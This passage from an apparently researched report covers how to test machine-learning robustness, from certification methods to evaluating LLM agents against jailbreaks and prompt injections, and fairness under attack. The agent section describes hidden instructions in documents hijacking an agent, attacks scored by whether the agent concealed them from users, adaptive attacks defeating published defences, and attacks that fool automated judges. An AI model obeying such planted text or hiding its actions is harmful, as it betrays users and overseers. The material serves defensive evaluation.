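| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

For the Madry method, half the usual budget restored 61.13% of the learned canaries. The three methods have similar robust accuracies but very different canary results, so the audit detects something that average robust accuracy does not.

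The 91% figure probably overstates how often an attacker could fool the Madry model, because canaries should be easier to attack than ordinary inputs. A canary might be a picture of a cat that the model has learned to call a dog, so the attack has to restore "cat", the label that most of the training data supports. The comparison between methods is also imperfect, because each one learned a different share of the false labels.

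The audit requires the training data and at least one new training run, so it tests a training method and can't be applied to a model already in use. An easier option for a deployed model is to sort the test inputs by the smallest successful change and examine the weakest 1% or 5%. If these are mostly large loans, or mostly applicants from one group, the model has an important weakness that the average doesn't show.

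### Proofs that use random noise

Certified robustness gives the lower bound. Randomised smoothing, one of the main methods, turns a classifier *f* into another classifier *g*. To classify an input, *g* makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise on each feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change *g* is certain to withstand. With two categories, the argument goes as follows:

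1. Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the answer A on a noisy copy of the input. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The answer of *g* stays the same as long as *f* still gives A on more than half of the cloud.
2. The value of *p* doesn't reveal where *f* gives the other answer, so the proof assumes the worst case. This is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and the other answer everywhere beyond it.
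3. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a share *p* of the cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from the original input.
4. After the shift, the share on the near side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The certified radius is therefore

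$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If the lender adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the approved applicant's three figures, the formula approves about 90.5% of the copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.905) is 1.31, the radius is 0.1 × 1.31 = 0.131, which is the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing gives the exact distance for any linear classifier with two categories. For other models, the radius is usually smaller than the true distance, because it assumes the worst boundary that would produce the same approval rate.

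With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. This is an L2 distance over the whole image, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.003, or less than one grey level out of 255. An attacker who concentrates the change on 100 values can alter each by about 30 levels. Under the RobustBench budget for ImageNet, an attacker can change every value by 4 levels. That is an L2 distance of about 6.1, and the certificate doesn't cover a change that large.

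The tester can only estimate *p* by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty. The number of samples also limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The same agreement across 100,000 copies gives a radius of 1.91.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model *g*, so a company that certifies *g* but releases the ordinary model *f* has proved nothing about its product. Releasing *g* requires running the model many times for each answer and usually lowers accuracy. One of the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues tested at σ = 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 57%. It was certifiably correct on 37% of images at a radius of 1 and on 19% at a radius of 2.

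The canary audit provides some independent support for these proofs. For a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, no attack restored a canary's true label within its certified radius, although the average certified radius was only 0.061 for canaries, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images.

### Proofs that follow the calculation

Bound propagation can prove that the original network is robust, without adding noise. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input and works out the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. If the correct category's score is the highest throughout the final range, no permitted change can alter the answer.

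The ranges can become too wide. For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two neurons that each pass on *x*. Its output is the first neuron minus the second, plus 0.5, so it is always 0.5. But if the tool only records that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, it computes an output range of −0.5 to 1.5 and can't prove that the output is positive.

The tool can fix this in two ways. It can keep a formula for each neuron in terms of the input, so that *x* cancels out and the answer is exactly 0.5. Or it can split the problem into smaller ones, which is known as branch and bound. If it divides the input range into quarters, the two neurons differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter, so the output is always at least 0.25. In a larger network, the tool may also have to consider separately the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off, and the number of cases can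 double with each neuron it splits.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines both remedies and runs on graphics processors. It came first in the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The competition gives each tool a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit, with at most six hours for a whole set of problems.

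Such tools can now handle much larger networks. In 2018, checking one input on a network with a few hundred neurons could take hours. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at about 100,000 neuron outputs, and only for networks trained in a restrictive way. The problems in the 2025 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form, though the tools did not necessarily solve every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also lists proofs for vision transformers, a newer type of image model. In many of those cases only one tool produced a result, typically in under two seconds.

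Besides a high parameter count, a wider budget makes a network harder to verify because it widens the ranges. A network is easier to verify if its developers trained it for that purpose, but such training can reduce accuracy. In the canary audit, a network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 35.94% on CIFAR-10, while the same design with Madry's adversarial training reached 84.22%.

Small models of tabular data are more promising candidates. The tool takes a separate range for each input, which suits the limits in a threat model. For the fraud model, the tester can fix the account age at a single value, let the amount vary between 200 euros and the card's limit, and run one proof for each type of merchant. Fields that the system computes from others still need extra work, because independent ranges would include impossible combinations.

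A proof also depends on the software that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claim that a property fails only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Certified inputs are worth attacking as well, since a single success within the certified range shows that something is wrong with the certificate.

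The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) sets out a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. A test that consists only of attacks doesn't follow that methodology, however thorough it is.

### CLEVER, an estimate that resembles a proof

Some tools report a number that is easy to mistake for a certificate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such number, CLEVER, which estimates the lower bound without running an attack. If *m* is the correct category's lead over a rival, and *L* is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink anywhere near the input, then no change smaller than *m* ÷ *L* can remove the lead. For the lender's applicant, *m* is 0.3 and *L* is 2.29, which again gives 0.131.

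This would be a proof if the tester knew *L*, but calculating *L* exactly is impractical for a large network. CLEVER instead measures the gradient at random points nearby and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large values. If the estimate of *L* is too low, the score overstates the model's robustness.

Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gave a counterexample much like the lender's rounding. If a fragile network rounds its inputs to 256 levels, nearly every random point has a gradient of zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and therefore extremely robust. Rounding errors inside a computer can have the same effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

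Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they meant the score for designers who know the network fully and can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding step. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images, skipping any that the network misclassified. The average score against the runner-up category was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer raised the score.

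The reply deals with the counterexample only because the tester knows which step to replace. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who is aware of such a step could remove it, so the objection about unnoticed failures still stands. The scores were lower on average than the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.206 for the original network), but this gives little reassurance because the smallest successful change could be smaller than both.

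The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes the CLEVER metric, which Nicolae and colleagues correctly describe as an estimate. It can be useful for quickly comparing two versions of a model, but a test report shouldn't count any input as certified based on its CLEVER score.

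## Testing language models and agents

A credit model takes a fixed set of numbers and returns one of two answers, so a tester can say exactly how much an input may change and which answer is wrong. A language model can accept and return almost any text. The number of changed words is not a sensible perturbation budget, because adding "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, while an attacker can rewrite a whole page and still ask for the same thing. The tester has to set other limits on the attacker, such as which text they control, how much they know about the system and how many times they can try.

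A successful attack is also harder to recognise, because there is usually no single correct reply and someone has to judge each one. Since most language models choose their words partly at random, an attack that fails once may work when sent again.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose the invented lender adds an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools. The agent chats with customers, summarises applicants' documents for loan officers, updates files and sends emails.

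A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce something its developer prohibits. For example, a customer might persuade the agent to explain how to forge a payslip. In a direct prompt injection, the user's message overrides the instructions of the company running the system, such as a lender's rule against revealing its approval threshold. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material that the model reads while working for someone else. An applicant could hide text in a bank statement telling the agent to mark the income as verified, and the loan officer who asked for a summary might never find out.

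The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls indirect injection "agent hijacking". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the attack works because the developer's instructions and outside data generally reach the model in one input, with no clear separation between them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which go against the intentions of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which go against those of the user. A jailbreak usually produces harmful content, while a prompt injection may leak private data or delete files. Testers therefore mostly examine what the model wrote when testing for jailbreaks and what the agent did when testing for prompt injections.

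### Planning the test

The lender should first define the outcomes that must not happen in terms that someone can check. For example, "the agent emails a customer's file to an outside address" can be scored, while "the agent behaves unsafely" is too vague. The lender should also report each outcome separately. In one of CAISI's experiments, five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but some succeeded far more often than others, and the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. A low success rate for stealing files may matter more than a high one for sending harmless emails.

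Testers next decide where the attacks come from. A fixed set of prompts is easy to run and repeat, but it goes out of date quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a benchmark drawn from 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, whose attacks initially succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent tested. According to TechFeed, Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark because Claude models resisted almost every attack in it.

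A fixed set of prompts can also exaggerate newer models' improvement over earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, uses jailbreak prompts that other models wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly on them. To check that Astra had not learned to resist only one kind of attacker, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training.

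Testers can instead create attacks for the system under test. In an automated search, a program, often another language model, proposes an attack, checks the result and tries again. Human testers cost more but tend to be more inventive. When CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team of testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks and measured their success on the rest, so the result doesn't depend on tricks that suit a single task.

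The lender also needs to measure how the agent treats harmless requests, since an agent that refuses everything has a perfect security score. If the agent reads 10,000 documents a day and five contain an attack, a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless documents will stop about 200 of them to catch at most five attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes correct triggers, so the share of sessions interrupted by mistake must be lower.

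### Checking the judge

A simple program can detect whether some attacks worked, for example by checking whether the agent sent the email. Such a check is reliable for that action, but it can miss the same harm done another way. Judgement is needed to decide whether a reply contains usable instructions for forgery, and when there are thousands of replies, testers usually have another language model assess them.

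Even a fairly accurate judge can give a very wrong result when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are real successes, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also wrongly flags 5% of failures. It will flag 9 real successes and about 50 failures, so the test will report a success rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. If the tester knows both error rates, a correction is possible:

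$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.9 - 0.05} = 0.01$$

The correction is fragile, however. If the tester believes that the false alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, the formula gives 2.2%.

It is safer for people to label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then to compare their labels with the verdicts. The tester needs separate rates for false flags and missed successes, because a judge that never flags anything would still agree with people on 99% of these replies. When the judge flags only a few dozen replies, people can read all of them, plus a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 unflagged replies and find no successes, about 1% of all the unflagged replies could still be successes. That would be nine missed successes, as many as the judge found.

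Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges have the same weaknesses as other machine-learning models, so an automated search that uses one to measure success may find attacks that fool the judge without causing any harm. They checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The formula from the card-fraud example, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts. When *q*, the chance per attempt, is 1%:

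| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

As the last row shows, if the true success rate is 1%, a tester who makes 300 attempts will see no successes 4.9% of the time, so 300 failures in a row are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. This is the same 3 ÷ *n* limit as for robust accuracy, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

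Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one scenario in ten has a 10% attack success rate per attempt, and attacks on the other nine never succeed. The average is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will succeed in about 10% of them, not 63%.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan:

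| Attempts | Measured | Predicted from the first row if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | – |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

CAISI's five malicious tasks are a more extreme case. Their average success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, while the formula predicts almost 100%.

An attacker who learns from earlier attempts, as the card thief did, is more likely to succeed on later ones, and an attack that works once may work in many other places. The operator may also notice repeated attempts and block the account. Because these effects can raise or lower the success rate, the tester should measure success over several attempts directly rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

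The limit of 1% after 300 failed attacks also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the tester sent 300 well-known prompts from the internet, the result gives almost no evidence about whether a new attack designed for this system would succeed.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest recent test that required attackers to hide what they had done was a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize fund. Gray Swan hosted it, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it contributed to the analysis methodology.

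*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tests in which participants tried to get AI agents to take specified harmful actions. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as email, 15 involved coding and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant could fill in one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. The participant could see the conversation up to that point, but the organisers at first hid which model was answering.

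In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included whether the reply hid the attack from the user, and every score had to be above 7. The scoring model did not receive the attacker's text, which made it harder to manipulate. Gray Swan chose the threshold of 7 based on its experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

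After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts from 464 people against 13 models. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates per attempt, which for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

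Despite the low figure for Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%). They made about 12,000 attempts against the model, an average of roughly 320 per scenario, so even the scenarios that nobody broke could have a true success rate of around 1%.

The rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent's reply hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its headline figure, but in almost half of those cases its reply failed the second judge. If a lender's agent has already sent away a customer's file, an honest summary afterwards helps somewhat but doesn't undo the disclosure.

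Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. This is reasonable as far as the attacker's knowledge goes, and the organisers also turned off vendors' separate filters, which would have stopped some attempts. But more skilled people, or the same people with more time, could have found further attacks, and the test excluded attacks that take several turns.

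They then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all the models. Attacks that had beaten strong models often worked on others too. The 44 selected for Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those selected for the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 very similar attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A tester with a small budget would learn most from attacks that have beaten the strongest models, but these are hard to get. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan released publicly worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so resisting them is poor evidence of security.

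Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. In the competition itself, each attack was tried only once per model, so small differences between the models' results may be partly luck.

### Adaptive tests of published defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models against attacks tailored to each defence. For most of these defences, the previously reported attack success rate was near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table gives one example of each kind of defence.

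| Kind of defence | Example | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that screens the input | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON, which reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

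Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four screening models, and the other three each failed more than 90% of the time.

The attacks came from automated methods and from an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while people succeeded in every case. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a case counted as a human success if any participant solved it. A company with three testers is therefore unlikely to match the human result. Nasr and colleagues recommend using both methods and telling human testers how the defence works.

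These results resemble the earlier failures of defences for image classifiers. However, automated attacks on images are strong enough to serve as a standard first test, while Nasr and colleagues found that automated attacks on text are less reliable. Finding no weakness with an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier tested with AutoAttack.

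The study aimed to show whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort this would take, and gave the attackers large amounts of computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that a screening model can still stop careless attackers even if such a well-resourced one defeats it. The effort required is also useful to measure, and according to NIST (2026), CAISI has built an automated system that measures how much searching it takes to exploit different models.

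### Reading prompt-injection results in system cards

AI companies usually publish injection results in a system card when they release a model. The figures are easy to misread because the same model can have many different success rates. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least these seven:

| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
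| Gray Swan competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Rerun of selected attacks | Attacks that succeeded, all of which had beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success with one attempt | 4.7% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Attempts that succeeded | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | 1.4% |

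The browser figures are from Anthropic, whose automated attacker combined techniques already known to work. All seven figures are correct, but a company choosing a model could make Opus 4.5 look excellent or alarming by quoting only one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported newer models' results on Gray Swan benchmarks that grew out of its competitions. TechFeed gives the figures for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's card gives those for GPT-6 Astra:

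| Model | Attacks in the benchmark | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% |

Opus 5 can be fairly compared with Opus 4.8, and Astra with Sol, because the models in each pair faced the same attacks. Both companies cut the attack success rate by roughly two thirds. These results don't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5, because the two benchmarks contain different attacks and the companies may have had different safeguards switched on. To compare those two models, one tester would have to run both on the same attacks with the same settings.

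The number of attempts also affects this comparison. Opus 5's 0.2% rate is for a single attempt, so comparing it with Astra's 8.5% would greatly exaggerate the gap.

Astra improved on Sol much more in OpenAI's own test than in Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's test, Sol resisted indirect injection in 96.23% of queries and Astra in 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, they became only about three times rarer. The two tests count different things, and OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train and to test Astra, so Astra had probably become especially good at resisting that attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark is the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

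Even an outside benchmark of fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. But VentureBeat reports that when an adaptive Gray Swan tool attacked the same model in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The settings differ, so the attacker's adaptation does not explain the whole gap.

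For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, up to about 2.3% of others could still be vulnerable. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software. A lender that builds its own agent on Opus 5 doesn't necessarily get the same safeguards, so it has to run its own test. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in complex business tasks.

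Jailbreak results need similar care. In one OpenAI test, an attacker talks to the model and can adjust the attack in response. The model passes only if it resists all of a set number of attempts. OpenAI runs this test without the additional filters that protect the model in operation, so it measures only one layer of the defence.

### What scanners such as garak can do

Few companies can organise a competition, and many start with an automated scanner. A well-known free one is garak, which NVIDIA maintains. Its many "probes" each send prompts aimed at one type of weakness, and its "detectors" check whether the replies show that weakness. The probes cover known jailbreaks, prompt injections, disguised instructions, leaks of training data, offensive output and other faults. Garak reports a failure rate for each probe.

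This is a quick way to find out whether a model is vulnerable to attacks that anyone can download, and to repeat the check after an update. A high failure rate is a good reason to investigate further, but a low one is much less informative because most of the prompts are fixed and public, so developers may have trained their models to resist them. Some probes adjust their attacks to the model's replies, but they aren't designed around a particular company's defences.

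The detectors also make mistakes. One looks for standard refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a failure, even if the reply is harmless nonsense. As with any other automated judge, a tester should read a sample of the replies before quoting garak's percentages.

A standard scan also usually sends text to a model and checks the reply. For the lender's agent, that leaves out the bank statements it reads, the files it can change and the emails it can send, which is where an indirect injection would do damage. The lender can write its own probes and connect garak to the whole agent, but it must then build a safe copy of the system, with invented customers and a mail server that delivers nothing, and write checks for each prohibited outcome. It also needs a separate set of ordinary requests, because a scan for weaknesses doesn't measure how often the agent turns away honest applicants.

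## Combining robustness tests with fairness tests

A tester can run a robustness tool and a fairness tool on the same model and still miss problems that involve both. Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, scored neural networks on credit, hospital and income data using the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and metrics from AI Fairness 360. But they measured robustness across all groups together and scored fairness separately. Such results can't show whether one group is easier to attack than another, or whether a fair model stays fair when people manipulate their inputs.

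Testers can break down robustness results by group with little extra work. They already have the attacked records and can use the row numbers to match each one to the person's group, even if the model doesn't use group as an input.

### Robust accuracy for each group

Suppose a test set holds 700 people from group A and 300 from group B, and the model is equally accurate for both before the attack.

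| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Correct before the attack | 630 (90%) | 270 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Correct after the attack | 560 (80%) | 180 (60%) | 740 (74%) |
| Attack success rate | 11% | 33% | 18% |

The overall figure of 74% does not show the gap of 20 percentage points between groups, and a fairness test that compares clean accuracy finds no difference. When clean accuracies differ, the attack success rate is a better comparison because it excludes errors the model makes without an attack.

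The 20-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With a tenth as many people in each group, the margin would be 20 points, and the gap could be mostly chance. If attacks are too slow to run on everyone, the tester should sample a larger share of the smaller group and correct for this when calculating the overall figure. Counting wrongful approvals separately from wrongful refusals also helps, since a lender's customers suffer mainly from the refusals.

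Equal accuracy can hide unequal robustness because accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary people fall, and not on how far away from it they are. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call a difference in distance "robustness bias". For a group *G* and a budget τ, they measure it as

$$RB(G, \tau) = \bigl|P(d(x) > \tau \mid x \in G) - P(d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin G)\bigr|$$

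Here *d*(*x*) is the distance from *x* to the boundary, and both probabilities cover only people whom the model classifies correctly. In the example, the attack fails to change the model's prediction for 89% of these people in group A and 67% in group B, so the robustness bias is 22 percentage points.

Nanda and colleagues divided five image datasets into 151 groups, mostly by category but also by sex and race for photographs of faces. For a simple linear model, they could calculate each image's exact distance from the decision boundary. Two minimum-change attacks, one of them Carlini-Wagner, each matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 groups (83%). Randomised smoothing matched it for only 101 (67%), compared with about half for guessing, partly because smoothing changes the model before measuring it. A tester who wants to know which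 group is worse off should therefore not rely on certified radii alone.

They also examined networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph, a task they consider flawed. By the smoothing measure, every network's predictions were less robust for people the dataset labels as black than for others, and more robust for those it labels as Asian. Results for some age groups varied by network. The gaps therefore seem to come partly from the data and partly from the model, so a tester needs to measure them again after retraining.

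If the search for adversarial examples works poorly on one group, the model will look more robust for that group than it is, so the checks on attack strength are worth repeating for each group.

### Fairness metrics on attacked data

The tester can also recalculate the fairness metrics after the attack. Suppose the invented lender approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. If people in group A learn to game the model and raise their approval rate to 60%, the ratio falls to 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. The model then no longer meets this rule of thumb, even though the lender has changed nothing and nobody in group B has lost a loan. The ratio drops below 0.8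 once group A's approval rate passes 56.25%.

If both groups gained 10 points, the ratio would be 55 ÷ 60 = 0.92, slightly better than before. So the result depends on how much easier gaming is for one group than the other. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models this by letting the difficulty of changing features differ between groups. In one of its examples, a candidate pays for help that raises an exam score without improving readiness for college, which is easier for wealthier families. A tester without evidence about this difference can run the attack with the same budget for both groups, then with a larger budget for each in turn.

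A fairness correction can make this problem worse. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) compares a classifier adjusted for group fairness with an ordinary one. In one setting, gaming makes the adjusted classifier less fair than the ordinary one exactly when its threshold is higher. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that a firm that enforces fairness without accounting for gaming can get a different result from the one it intended.

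The direction of the attack matters here. People game a lending model to get approved, so a test of selection rates should push records towards approval. An untargeted attack gets bad borrowers approved and good ones refused, and these changes can cancel out, because a group's selection rate is

$$\text{selection rate} = \pi \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{FPR}$$

where π is the share of good borrowers in the group, TPR is the true positive rate, and FPR is the share of bad borrowers who get a loan. Suppose a group has 500 of each, and the lender approves 400 good and 100 bad borrowers. If an attack changes this to 250 and 250, the selection rate is still 50%, although 150 good borrowers have lost their loans. The true positive rate falls from 80% to 50%, so a tester who recalculates both metrics will notice.

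Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured both robustness and fairness on 45,222 US census records. Their models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 without using sex as an input. The attack, a ten-step PGD, could change six numerical columns by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The table gives averages over three runs for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. A positive gap means a higher rate for men.

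| Training | Test data | Balanced accuracy | Gap in selection rates (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 76.45% | 18.95 | 12.21 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 64.12% | 23.85 | 13.98 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 74.02% | 18.48 | 17.32 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 71.88% | 19.18 | 16.06 |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the selection gap | Clean | 69.14% | 9.13 | −2.97 |
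| Adversarial, with a limit on the selection gap | Attacked | 67.30% | 9.17 | −2.74 |

The attack widened the gap between men's and women's selection rates in the ordinary model by about 5 points. Adversarial training prevented most of this widening but left the original gap almost unchanged. Limiting the gap during training halved it, mainly by lowering men's selection rate by 8.39 points; women's rose by 0.95.

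The limit also appears to reverse the gap in true positive rates, though the runs differed too much for a result of −2.97 to be conclusive. With the tightest limit, the gap under attack reached −19.87 points, a clear reversal. A tester who looked only at selection rates would see steady progress towards fairness.

The attack is not very realistic. It could change a person's age, and it could alter the years of education without changing the matching education category, which produces impossible records. It was also designed to cause errors, so an attacker who set out to widen the gap could probably widen it further.

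### How adversarial training spreads its benefits

Adversarial training can protect some kinds of input much better than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each category. The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Category | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
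|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Robust accuracy was 0% in all four categories before adversarial training and rose in every one. It rose least for cats, which also lost 23.5 points of clean accuracy, compared with 4.3 for cars.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two categories, one more spread out than the other. In a version with a single score, suppose the easy category has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard category has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off that minimises the average error is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy category and 12.1% of the hard one. If an attacker can move every score by 1 towards the other category, adversarial training has to separate means of −1 and 1, and the best cut-off moves to 0.24. On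 unaltered data, the new cut-off lowers the easy category's error to 1.3% but raises the hard category's to 18.9%.

These categories are kinds of object, so the results don't show that adversarial training harms groups of people. It could harm a group whose records were harder to classify, for example because the data described its members less precisely. The evidence from census data is mixed. Rivas and Frank cite earlier work in which adversarial training made a fairness measure worse, but in their own experiment it barely changed the selection gap on clean data. The gap in true positive rates rose from 12.21 to 17.32 points for logistic regression but changed little for a small neural network.

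Some training methods partly correct this imbalance. Xu and colleagues gave the weaker categories more weight and a larger budget during training. This reduced the error under attack in the worst category from 82.7% to 69.5%, while the average error on clean images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) uses another training method and reports large gains for cats and deer, with slightly worse results for some of the strongest categories. Both methods address differences between image categories, so a lender would have to check whether they help its own customers.

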